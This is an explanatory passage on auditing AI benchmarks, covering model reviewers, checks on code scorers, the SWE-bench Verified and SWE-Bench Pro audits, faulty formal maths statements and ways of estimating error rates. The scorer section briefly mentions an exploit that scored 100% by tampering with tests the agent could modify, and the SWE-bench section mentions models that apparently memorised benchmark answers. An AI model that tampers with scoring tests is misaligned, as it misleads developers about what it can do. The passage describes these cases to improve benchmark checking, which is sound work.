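### Two audits of the same questions

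Two teams have used language models to audit MedAraBench, a set of Arabic multiple-choice questions on medicine. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 scored each question on ten criteria, worth one point each. Native speakers then reviewed every question that either model scored below 7 or that the two models scored very differently. They discarded 33 questions and kept 4,927.

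*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic language models, describes an audit that removed 896 (18.2%) of what appear to be the same 4,927 questions.

The later audit used stronger models, but the scoring rule probably explains part of the gap. A question with a wrong answer key but good spelling, clear wording and no cultural problems might lose only one or two of its ten points and still pass. A review form should flag an item for a single fatal fault instead of combining that fault with minor ones in a total score.

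The Jais team started with every item that at least one of several strong models had missed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then separately reviewed each item, with access to the answer key, and judged whether it had a fault that kept it from being answered or scored reliably. The team removed an item only if all three models found such a fault, even if they found different ones. Across 15 benchmark sets, the audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%.

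Suppose each of three reviewers catches 80% of faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, independently of the others. They review 1,000 items, 200 of them faulty.

| Flags needed | Faulty items caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 1 |
| At least two | 179 | 22 |
| At least one | 198 | 217 |

Requiring all three models to flag an item makes sense if nobody will check the flags, as with most of the Jais removals, but two are enough if a person will read them. The table underestimates how many sound items would be wrongly flagged, because models often make the same mistakes.

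One of the removed items appears to be the problem about Marin and Nancy's apples, in an Arabic translation of GSM8K. According to *Jais 3*, the two people eat four apples a day in total in the Arabic text, so the right answer is 120, while in the English version it is 240. The answer key is 150 in both versions. A reviewer working from memory of the English problem would have noticed that 150 was wrong but suggested 240 as the correction.

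Arabic-speaking annotators checked a random sample of the removed items, but the report doesn't give the number of removals they upheld. That number matters because a filter can flag mostly sound items, as happened in the audit of IslamicTurathBench, the benchmark on classical Islamic scholarship. Gaben and colleagues flagged an item, without asking models whether it was sound, if two leading models both scored badly on it, if its source passage didn't match, or if two model graders differed by at least half a mark. This flagged 462 of the 3,465 items, and experts confirmed faults in 112 of them, or 24%. Deleting every flagged item would have removed 350 sound questions, a tenth of the benchmark. The experts repaired all 112 faulty items. Most repairs changed the wording or the reference answer, and only 12 changed the key of a multiple-choice question.

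### The circularity objection

If the models that review a benchmark resemble the models it tests, the review can inflate the tested models' scores. Suppose strong models share an error about a drug. They all get a question wrong because of it, the model reviewers mark the correct key as wrong, and the question is removed. Every strong model's score then rises, although none of them has improved. A model reviewer may also prefer answers it would have given itself. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of Arabic benchmarks, raises a similar concern about models that grade answers.

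In the Jais audit, two of the three reviewers, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also among the models being scored. Removing the 896 MedAraBench questions raised their scores by 14.3 and 14.0 points. Two models that were not reviewers gained almost as much, Qwen3.5-397B by 13.9 points and the largest Jais model by 13.7, so being a reviewer added about half a point at most.

That doesn't answer the objection about shared mistakes, because all strong models would benefit from those. The weakest model in the comparison, Hala-1.2B, gained only 1.1 points. We should expect a small gain if the removed keys were wrong, since weak models often miss the right answer anyway, but also if the keys were right and only strong models shared the mistake. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is correct.

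Memory can have the opposite effect, because a reviewer may accept a wrong key that it remembers. *From Small to Large* tested how familiar models were with its medical questions by showing them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best model succeeded 27% of the time. When the researchers gave models the first half of a question and asked for the rest, naming the dataset hardly helped: 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly word for word, compared with 4 when the dataset wasn't named. The models seem to know the material better than the exact text, but a model can remember a key without remembering the question's wording. Shuffling the answer options is an easy precaution, since it makes a remembered letter useless.

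The safeguards in the procedure answer parts of the objection. Random controls show whether a reviewer flags everything, but not whether it shares other models' mistakes. Mixing the controls with the suspected items, without saying which are which, stops the reviewer from treating suspicion of an item as evidence that it is wrong. Using reviewers from different developers reduces the preference for one company's answers, but it helps less with errors that all the models learned from the same texts. Only a person who works out the answer independently, from sources or by calculation, can catch those shared errors. That person should answer before reading the model's argument, so that the argument doesn't influence the answer.

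### Testing a model reviewer

A model reviewer needs a test of its own before anyone relies on its flags. One way is to plant faults:

1. Collect items whose keys people have verified independently, including hard ones.
2. Damage some of them. Replace the key with a tempting wrong answer, delete a fact the question needs, or add a second correct option.
3. Mix the damaged items with the intact ones and run the full procedure.
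4. Work out the reviewer's recall on the damaged items and its false-alarm rate, the share of intact items that it flags.

A reviewer's precision also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. In a benchmark of 1,000 items with 60 faulty ones, it flags 54 faulty and 47 sound items, so its precision is 53%. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 items that a screen has already picked out, half of them faulty, it flags 450 faulty and 25 sound items, so its precision is 95%.

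The planted faults also have to be subtle. *From Small to Large* ran a similar test on a model that judged whether two questions ask the same thing. The model accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 pairs that didn't match. On a set that included closer calls, such as short questions about a related fact, it recognised only 84% of the true matches, though it still rejected 96% of the others. (The verdicts in that harder test came from another language model.)

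Faults that people have already found and repaired are more realistic than planted ones. Wang and colleagues ran their agent on the part of BIXBench in which experts had corrected 24 faults. With Claude Opus 4.6, it found 15 of them, or 19 counting partial matches. The system in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* found 13 with the same model, and also 19 counting partial matches. Half of the 28 findings from Wang and colleagues' agent fully matched a known fault. Its true precision may be higher, because the experts may have missed some faults.

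The reviewer's verdicts can also be compared with those of experts who haven't seen them. In *From Small to Large*, a veterinarian checked 50 of the model grader's verdicts on medical answers and agreed with 49. But the veterinarian's form showed each verdict and the grader's reason for it, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement.

The alternative annotator test, published in 2025, avoids this by having at least three experts judge the same items independently. It excludes one expert at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining experts about as often as the excluded expert does, with a small allowance for the model because it is cheaper. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the experts.

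A model that calls every item correct could pass such a test on a typical benchmark, just as a person who marked all 200 refund items correct without reading them would agree with the shop's reviewers more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. On the much worse set, where each reviewer flagged 92 of the 200 items, the same model would agree with each reviewer on only 54% of the items, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 92%. The sample that the experts review should therefore contain many faulty items, even if the benchmark doesn't.

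## Checking tasks that are scored by running code

Many newer benchmarks score answers by running code instead of comparing them with an answer key. If a task asks a model to repair a program, many different repairs could be right, so the benchmark runs a set of tests and accepts any repair that passes. Because the scorer determines which outputs count as right, a reviewer has to check it as carefully as an answer key. Most items also come with a reference solution, which is only one of the outputs that should pass.

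A scorer can mark a correct output wrong (a false rejection) or an incorrect output right (a false acceptance). Suppose the shop asks models to write a function, `refund_due(price, days)`, that returns the full price if the customer brings the item back within 30 days and 0 otherwise. The shop tests that a $20 item gives 20 after 10 days and 0 after 45 days. A function that returns 0 for any item brought back after day 20 passes both tests, which is a false acceptance. If the shop adds a test that the function must also print "Sorry, too late" for late items, correct functions that print nothing will fail, which is a false rejection.

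### Six checks, in order

1. Run the reference solution. It must pass.
2. Run an empty solution and several deliberately wrong ones. They must fail.
3. Write a second correct solution in a different way. It must pass.
4. Compare each test with the task description.
5. Run everything several times. The verdicts must not change.
6. Read models' attempts on the tasks that nobody solves.

*VerifierBench* (2026) explains why the first three checks should be used together. A correct solution reveals a scorer that rejects everything, and a wrong solution reveals one that accepts everything. Only a second correct solution reveals a scorer that accepts just the reference solution.

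Reference solutions fail surprisingly often. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the reference solutions of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models work through a computer's command line. The reference solution failed the tests on 22 tasks, the run produced no verdict on 10 more, and the environment didn't build on one. The team attributed these problems to its own setup and excluded the tasks. Anyone using the same setup without this check would have counted half the benchmark as failures by the models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* likewise covers only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that Epoch AI could validate on its own machines.

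Wrong solutions used to test a scorer need to be nearly right, because almost any scorer will reject an empty file. Zhang and colleagues made such solutions for 146 tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves airline or bank customers and the scorer mainly checks the state of a database afterwards. They took each reference solution and removed one step or changed one value to a neighboring one. On 89 tasks, the scorer rejected every altered solution. On 33, it rejected only 53% of them on average. On the other 24, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and on 23 of those an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

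One check of DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, removed one block of changed lines at a time from the reference solutions. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks. A few of the 36 may not reveal a fault in the tests, because a removed block can consist of comments. Someone therefore has to confirm that a damaged solution is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, 44 of 133 damaged solutions passed the tests, but 34 of the 44 still met every requirement of the task.

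You can check the wrong solutions themselves by deleting one test from the scorer. If all the wrong solutions still fail, they can't show whether that test works.

Some scorers check too little of the work to catch wrong solutions. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, one scorer checks a survival analysis by searching the script for five patterns of text, so it passes a script that replaces the survival times with random numbers. *VerifierBench* dropped 35 tasks from an edition of Terminal-Bench because the program that read the test report counted skipped tests as passes. Zhang and colleagues also describe an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving any task. The scorers ran their tests in an environment that the agent could modify and accepted the results without checking them. One of the deliberately wrong solutions should therefore try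 to tamper with the tests.

Testing a grader on wrong solutions won't show whether it rejects correct ones. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that grades code changes at Meta by comparing them with the change that engineers had accepted. The grader always passed the accepted change, and never passed an empty change, a change from another task, or padding of the right length. It passed a change containing half of the right files 8 to 28% of the time. But when engineers reviewed 58 of its verdicts on models' work, they found five wrong verdicts, all of them rejections. Each time, the task description had omitted a detail of the accepted change, and the grader penalized the model for leaving it out.

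A second correct solution can reveal a checker that rejects valid work, particularly if the person who wrote it hasn't seen the reference solution. Small variations on the reference take less work but test less. Adding a harmless extra lookup to the τ²-bench reference solutions led to no rejections. MCP-Atlas uses a language model to check answers against a list of facts, and the model rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 of 500 tasks.

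In the fourth check, the reviewer looks for the sentence in the description that requires each test, and for the test that checks each requirement. A test that no sentence requires can cause false rejections, and an untested requirement can cause false acceptances. Xiao and Cai found an untested requirement in TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks. In one task, the agent must tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. The scorer looks only for the totals, so a reply that gets the budget question wrong receives full credit.

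Repeated runs catch unstable tests, though three runs are rather few. If a test wrongly fails a correct solution one time in ten, three runs disagree only 27% of the time and ten runs 65%. This check matters most when the grader is a language model. The MCP-Atlas grader changed its verdict on 72 of the 500 tasks when it scored the same answer twice, even with its randomness setting at zero. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) also requires that scoring not alter the work being scored and that the order in which attempts are scored not affect the scores.

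Finally, reviewing failed attempts can reveal scoring errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failures on five benchmarks in which agents operate websites and other software, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10 to 22%). In most of these cases the scorer had rejected a correct attempt, and the rest came from broken tasks, such as ones that depended on a search engine that no longer existed. The error rate ranged from none of 24 failures on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on WebArena. Auditing only failures can't find incorrect attempts that the scorer accepted.

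### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench (2023) is a well-known benchmark that scores models by running code, and its history shows how hard it is to check such tasks well. Each task pairs a problem reported on GitHub in one of 12 Python projects with the fix that the project accepted. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests used for scoring. The scorer runs two sets of tests on the model's changed code. The first set failed before the accepted fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the problem is gone. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the model's change broke anything else.

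The people who wrote those tests wanted to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for others. One report, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, is about a setting called `copy` that has no effect. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they had settled on in discussion. A model could not work out that wording from the report.

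OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. The company hired 93 developers, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that its engineers had carefully labelled. Three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the report was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, and could note any other serious problem. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a severe rating.

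The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. It chose 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI accepted that the rule would discard some good tasks.

Both ratings concern false rejection. A reviewer who noticed that the tests would accept a wrong fix could say so only in the free-text field, and the tests did accept wrong fixes. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a tool for building websites. A complete fix has to change a function called `escape()` and also the code that processes web addresses, which depends on it. The tests check only what `escape()` returns, so a fix that leaves the other part broken passes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified were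 wrong. (METR's maintainers would have turned away about half of the passing changes, but they also judged whether the code was fit to merge.)

The obvious remedy for weak tests is to add more. *SWE-ABS* (2026) first writes tests for code that the fix affects and the existing tests don't reach. It then generates plausible wrong fixes that pass the existing tests and writes further tests to reject them. But new tests can also unfairly reject correct fixes. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team checked all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behavior of the reference solution. The team revised or removed those tests, and the strengthened benchmark then rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed. The share that were actually wrong could be lower, since some unfair tests may remain.

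### The tasks that models kept failing

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had climbed only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were holding them back, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results:

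| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Any serious fault | 59.4% |

An example of the first fault comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The report is a request for class diagrams that show type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The accepted fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A correct solution that gives the function any other name fails before the tests check any diagrams.

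The second fault appears in a task from SymPy, a program for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by a given number. The task description is a bug report that the function misses the answer 0 in certain cases. The accepted fix also resolved two other reports, and the tests cover all three, so a model that does exactly what the description asks fails the tests for the other two.

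The 59.4% is a share of the hardest tasks, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500. All 82 had passed the 2024 review, in which none of three developers gave a severe rating. One likely reason they passed is that a test that imports `get_annotation` looks reasonable next to a fix that defines it. The fault shows up when someone tries to solve the task without having seen the fix.

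A task may also be broken if a model unexpectedly passes it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the parameter and a guess that Django added it "around 4.1 or 4.2", so the model had apparently memorized Django's release notes. OpenAI then tested three models for this kind of memorization. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the task description and the exact fix.

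The sixth check should also cover tasks that some models solve. If a passing solution uses a name that appears nowhere in the description or the code, the model either guessed the name correctly or had been exposed to the answer. Either way, the task needs a closer look.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted about five months. SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to be harder and more realistic, with longer tasks, but its tasks and tests also come from the history of existing projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI published its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026.

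The audit began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents opened each project, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, repeating this several times per task. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgment. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis.

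The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. The engineers' judgments about the kind of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It did not name a replacement, but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

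The two reviews differed most on false acceptance, where weak tests let an incomplete solution pass. Weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents chose them for 4.1%, or about 30. The engineers also tended to find several faults in the same task, while the agents tended to settle on one.

OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it may come from how the agents worked. They studied failed attempts, and an unfair test produces an error message whenever it rejects a correct solution. A weak test lets an incomplete solution pass, so there is no failure to investigate. To find a weak test, someone has to read the description and notice that no test covers part of it.

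The filter also relied on failures, so it probably missed many tasks whose only fault is weak tests. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be well above 30%. On the other hand, OpenAI doesn't mention mixing any of those 445 in with the flagged tasks, so the engineers had reason to expect a fault in every task they saw.

### When a faulty program writes the answers

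Some benchmarks calculate the reference answers by running the reference solution. Checking that the solution matches those answers can't reveal a bug in it, because the answers will contain the same error.

Xiao and Cai found an error in the program that calculated the answer keys for RuleArena, which tests whether models can apply written rules, in this case the instructions on a US tax form. On one line, the taxpayer must subtract one amount from another and enter 0 if the result is zero or less. The program doesn't replace negative results with 0. In one case it carries forward −$1,090 and calculates a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owes $703. Correcting the error changed 27 of the 300 keys. A second program, written from the form by someone who hadn't seen the first, would have given different answers for those 27.

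A matching answer doesn't prove a program right either. In DeonticBench, which also tests legal rules, one reference program calculates the tax exemptions of a woman who supports her father. She should get $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for him. The program counts the father twice and leaves her out, but still arrives at the correct $4,000. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* sorts the faults of reference solutions into wrong logic, wrong handling of data and mismatched formats, and only the last is likely to show up as soon as someone runs the program.

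An error in a reference answer can also spread to later tasks. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, gives models its reference answers to some earlier tasks as solved steps. Xiao and Cai found that for some assets these answers understate how much a debtor can protect from creditors. On 69 test cases they built, Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, got 50 right with the original steps, 68 with corrected steps and all 69 with no steps.

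### Answers that don't match the key's wording

Even when the answer key is right, the program that compares it with the model's answer can mark a correct answer wrong because of a single character. One of LegalBench's tax tasks deletes decimal points before it reads the amount, so $259,487.13 becomes about 26 million dollars. Xiao and Cai kept the decimal point, fixed the scoring of cases where the correct tax is zero, and rescored the same answers from three models. The program had accepted 8 or 9 of each model's 96 answers before these changes, and it accepted 87 to 91 afterwards.

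Scorers for short-answer questions about pictures can also reject correct answers because of spelling or phrasing. For example, one question asks for the airline of a plane in a photo. The key is "Airfrance", so the scorer rejects "Air France". Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, had a language model review about 37,000 answers that the official scorers of six benchmarks had marked wrong. The model compared each answer with the key, without seeing the picture. On a sample of 570, people confirmed 97.6% of the answers that the model had accepted.

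On ST-VQA, where the answer is usually text in the photo, 28 to 48% of the supposed errors were acceptable answers, depending on the model. On a set of computer-written questions about charts, where most answers are numbers, only 0 to 4% were. The ranking of the four open models hardly changed, but developers study the errors to decide what to improve, and on ST-VQA they could end up trying to fix many answers that were already acceptable. Ye and colleagues reviewed only the answers that the scorers had rejected, so they can't say how many wrong answers the scorers accepted.

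A multiple-choice scorer needs a rule for answers that don't pick an option. In MMAD, where the question is whether an industrial part is defective, the scorer picks the option spelled most like the model's answer. One model wrote "The object is a nail," which the scorer matched to "Yes" and marked correct. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) compares scoring rules on the same stored answers. Pixtral-12B got 65.6% with the spelling rule and 44.4% when unreadable answers counted as wrong. The rule made no difference for three models that reliably name an option.

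Both rules score some answers wrongly. In a sample of 110 unreadable answers, the spelling rule marked 72% correct, although the models had committed to an option in only 23%. In 17% of the sample, the model had given the right answer in words, such as "No." instead of the letter, and the stricter rule marked it wrong. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks report how often models fail to name an option, along with scores under at least two rules.

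### Formal mathematics

In formal mathematics, the scorer is about as reliable as a program can be. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A proof that passes proves the statement in the file. The remaining risk is that the statement doesn't express the problem its author intended.

Lean's arithmetic conventions cause part of the trouble. With natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. So "(n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n" is false in Lean, because the left side is 1 when n = 0. No model can prove it, and a reader who thinks in ordinary arithmetic won't see why.

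A mistranslation can also make a problem trivial. An early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, described a repeating sequence with conditions that contradicted each other. Contradictory conditions can be used to prove anything, so a model could pass without doing any combinatorics.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of five benchmarks of this kind, about 10,000 problems in total. They got 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked proof that something was wrong. Some of these proofs show the same fault, because several versions are copied from one another. Half of the 398 concern one benchmark, ProverBench, and involve claims that its files take as given, which a prover could simply cite.

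The faults push scores both ways. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible as written. Two models had solved none of them, and afterwards they solved three and two. Statements that are weaker than the original problem have the opposite effect, because they are easier to prove. (One of the paper's own examples of a missing condition is harmless. It is a linear algebra exercise that leaves out the requirement of finite dimension, but the theorem holds in every vector space.)

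Checkers can't tell whether a statement captures the intended problem. In one test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its flags were right. A person still has to compare each statement with the intended problem.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compares the formal and ordinary-language versions of the 488 competition problems in miniF2F, for years the standard test in formal theorem proving. The two versions differed in more than half of the problems, and 16 of the formal statements were impossible to prove. Often the formal version was easier. A competition problem might require finding a value, while the formal version gives the value and requires only a proof that it is correct.

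One study used pairs of models, in which one model translated each problem into Lean and the other tried to prove the translation. With the strongest pair, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems. When people compared what the models had proved with the original problems, and gave no credit for heavily simplified versions, the figure fell to 49.2%.

The team corrected more than 300 statements and released two new versions. One keeps the simpler form of the problems but makes the two wordings match, and the other restores the original competition questions. On the version with matching wordings, the same pair of models scored 74.2% when judged by Lean and 69.7% by human judgment, so most of the gap had come from the benchmark. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a project led by Google DeepMind, reports that provers now routinely solve more than 99% of miniF2F. The whole original set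 includes 16 impossible problems, which limit any prover to 96.7%, so those scores presumably come from corrected versions.

*Formal Conjectures* is a collection of 7,559 formal statements, many of them open problems with no reference solution. Its contributors therefore test the definitions by adding and proving small, obviously true statements, over 2,000 so far. If a definition of "prime" made 4 prime, one of these proofs would fail. Automatic provers also regularly try to both prove and disprove each statement, and a person reads the results, most of which reveal faulty statements. The project has corrected 291 statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) similarly allows the AI that audits its statements to try to prove or disprove special cases.

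An easy proof doesn't always result from a flaw in the statement. In 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved the project's version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite this as a case of the system exploiting a statement weaker than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement did contain an extra assumption by mistake, but that the proof never used it. If so, the proof still holds without the assumption, and Lean can confirm that in seconds.

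## Estimating how many items in a dataset are wrong

The Formal Conjectures project has corrected 291 of its statements, but that count doesn't show how many faulty ones remain. The number of faults found by a screen, or by a review of suspicious items, is only a minimum, because nobody reviewed the other items. To estimate the total, reviewers need a random sample of all the items, including those nobody suspects.

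### A plain random sample

Suppose the shop draws 300 of its 5,000 messages at random, reviews them and finds 18 with wrong keys. The estimated error rate is 18 / 300 = 6%, and its standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 300) = 0.0137. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 3.3% to 8.7%, or roughly 165 to 435 of the 5,000 messages. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many reviews. A sample of 300 is almost as precise for a benchmark of 50,000 messages as for one of 5,000.

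If the sample contains no faults, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the shop can't be certain that every key is right. A more useful figure is the highest error rate that could plausibly produce a clean sample. If 1% of the keys were wrong, 300 random messages would contain no wrong key with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%. A clean sample of 300 therefore rules out rates above about 1% at the usual 95% level, but the shop could still have 50 wrong keys. The upper limit after a clean sample is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a clean sample of 100 still allows a rate of 3%.

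The simple formula also works badly when there are only a few faults, because the interval should then extend further above the estimate than below it, as the Wilson interval does. For 6 faults in 300 items, the simple formula gives 0.4% to 3.6%, and the Wilson interval is 0.9% to 4.3%.

### Combining a screen with a random sample

Suppose a screen flags 200 of a benchmark's 2,000 items, and reviewers find that 102 of the 200 are faulty. At least 102 / 2,000 = 5.1% of the benchmark is then faulty. The reviewers then check a random 300 of the 1,800 unflagged items and find 6 faulty ones.

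1. The flagged items contain 102 faults. This is a full count, so it has no sampling error.
2. The unflagged items contain an estimated 1,800 × 6 / 300 = 36 faults.
3. The total is 138 faults, or 6.9%.
4. Only the 36 is uncertain. Its margin is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 300) × 1,800 = 29 items, or about 1.4 percentage points of the whole benchmark.
5. The screen's recall is 102 / 138, about 74%.

With Wilson's interval for the 6 faults, the total ranges from 5.9 to 9.0% and the recall from 57 to 86%. A plain random sample of 500 items would have taken the same number of reviews and given a margin of error of 2.2 points. The combined design is more precise because it reviews every item in the pile that contains most of the faults, so that pile adds no sampling error.

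The reviewers have to judge flagged and unflagged items by the same standard, so it is best to shuffle them together and hide which ones the screen flagged.

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, combined a screen and a random sample to check BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. Their screen compares each key with the queries that four language models write for the same question. It flagged 656 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, or 42.8%. They also reviewed a random 200 questions by hand and found 68 faulty. In that sample the screen caught 91% of the faulty questions and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound ones, so

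flagged share = 0.91 × error rate + 0.11 × (1 − error rate)

Solving this for the error rate gives about 39%, with an interval of 33 to 45%.

The same reviews can also be used in the two-pile calculation. The screen flagged about 77 of the 200 sampled questions, and 62 of those were faulty. It passed the other 123, and 6 of those were faulty. Scaling up to the 656 questions flagged and 878 passed in the whole set gives 656 × 62 / 77 + 878 × 6 / 123 = 571 faults, or 37%. The interval is about 33 to 42%, which is somewhat narrower for the same number of reviews.

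### Sampling by subject

The two piles are a case of stratified sampling, in which reviewers divide the benchmark into groups, sample each group separately and weight the results by group size. The groups are often subjects. Suppose a benchmark of 2,000 questions covers three subjects, and reviewers check 100 questions from each:

| Subject | Questions | Faulty, of 100 checked | Estimated faults |
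|---|---|---|---|
| History | 1,200 | 3 | 36 |
| Law | 600 | 10 | 60 |
| Medicine | 200 | 40 | 80 |

The weighted estimate is 176 faults, or 8.8%. Dividing the 53 faults by the 300 questions without weighting gives 17.7%, twice as much, because medicine makes up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the benchmark. Gema and colleagues also weighted their 6.49% estimate for MMLU in this way.

Stratifying by subject reduces the overall margin of error only slightly here, from 3.2 points for a plain sample of 300 to 2.8. The better reasons to stratify are that every subject gets checked and each gets its own fault rate, although the margin for medicine, with 40 faults in 100 items, is still almost 10 points.

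Error rates can differ a lot between parts of a benchmark. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* found that error rates in BIRD vary by domain. In *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked 500 questions from ten databases in BIRD's training set and found that 54.4% were faulty. The rate ranged from 36% to 84% across databases, and rose from 40% for medium questions to 85% for the hardest.

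The usual formula gives the 54.4% a margin of 4.4 points, which is probably too narrow. Questions about the same database tend to share faults, because an annotator who misunderstands a column will get every question about it wrong. The rates also differ so much between databases that ten is a small sample, however many questions come from each. Taking a few questions from every database would give a better estimate than taking fifty from each of ten.

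### Reading published error rates

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a model kept failing, which means at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. The total could be estimated by also reviewing a random 100 of the other 362 tasks. If five of those were faulty, the estimated total would be about 100 tasks, or 20%.

In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) changed or removed 106 of the 1,082 annotations in MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDFs. One answer key, for example, gave the change in Amazon's return allowance as 60.3%, although the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the change was −60.3%. The 106 annotations are 9.8% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the benchmark's error rate, because Zhang looked for faults among the questions that one system answered confidently but got no marks for. Zhang writes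 that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured".

The true rate is probably higher. If the system gave the same wrong answer as the key, it was marked correct and the question was not reviewed. Zhang also didn't fully audit the counting and listing questions, which make up a third of the benchmark. A capable system disagrees with the key on about 95 of them, but Zhang couldn't prove the key wrong. If all 95 were faulty, the rate would be at least 18.6%.

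The estimate also depends on what counts as a fault. Some MMLongBench-Doc questions ask how many of something a document contains when there are none. Fourteen of these have the key 0, while 56 "how many" questions, some of them nearly identical in form, have the key "Not answerable". Zhang reviewed all 208 "Not answerable" keys and changed 14 to accept "none" or 0 as well, requiring that the page or picture exist and that the thing be verifiably missing from it. This covers a question about bicycles in a street photo that shows only cars and a truck, but not a question about pages the document doesn't have. An auditor who treated every inconsistent key as a fault would have reported many more faults.

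Some published intervals are for the share of items flagged rather than the share that are wrong. Degtiarev and colleagues flagged 134 questions in MMStar, or 8.9%, and give a Wilson interval of 7.6 to 10.5%. But they screened all 1,500 questions, so the flagged share is known exactly. It is not known how many of the flags are right. If reviewers confirmed 40% of them, MMStar would have 54 known wrong answer keys, and if they confirmed 90%, it would have 121. Neither number would include wrong keys that the screen missed.

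The share of items that a review flags can also be too low. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026, but a month later Epoch AI had corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Part of the increase may come from problems whose errors weren't fatal.

Even a random sample can give an error rate that is far too low, like the 5% that FrontierMath's human reviewers found. A margin of error covers only chance differences between the sample and the full dataset, not faults that the reviewers missed in the items they checked.

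### Why audits of BIRD disagree

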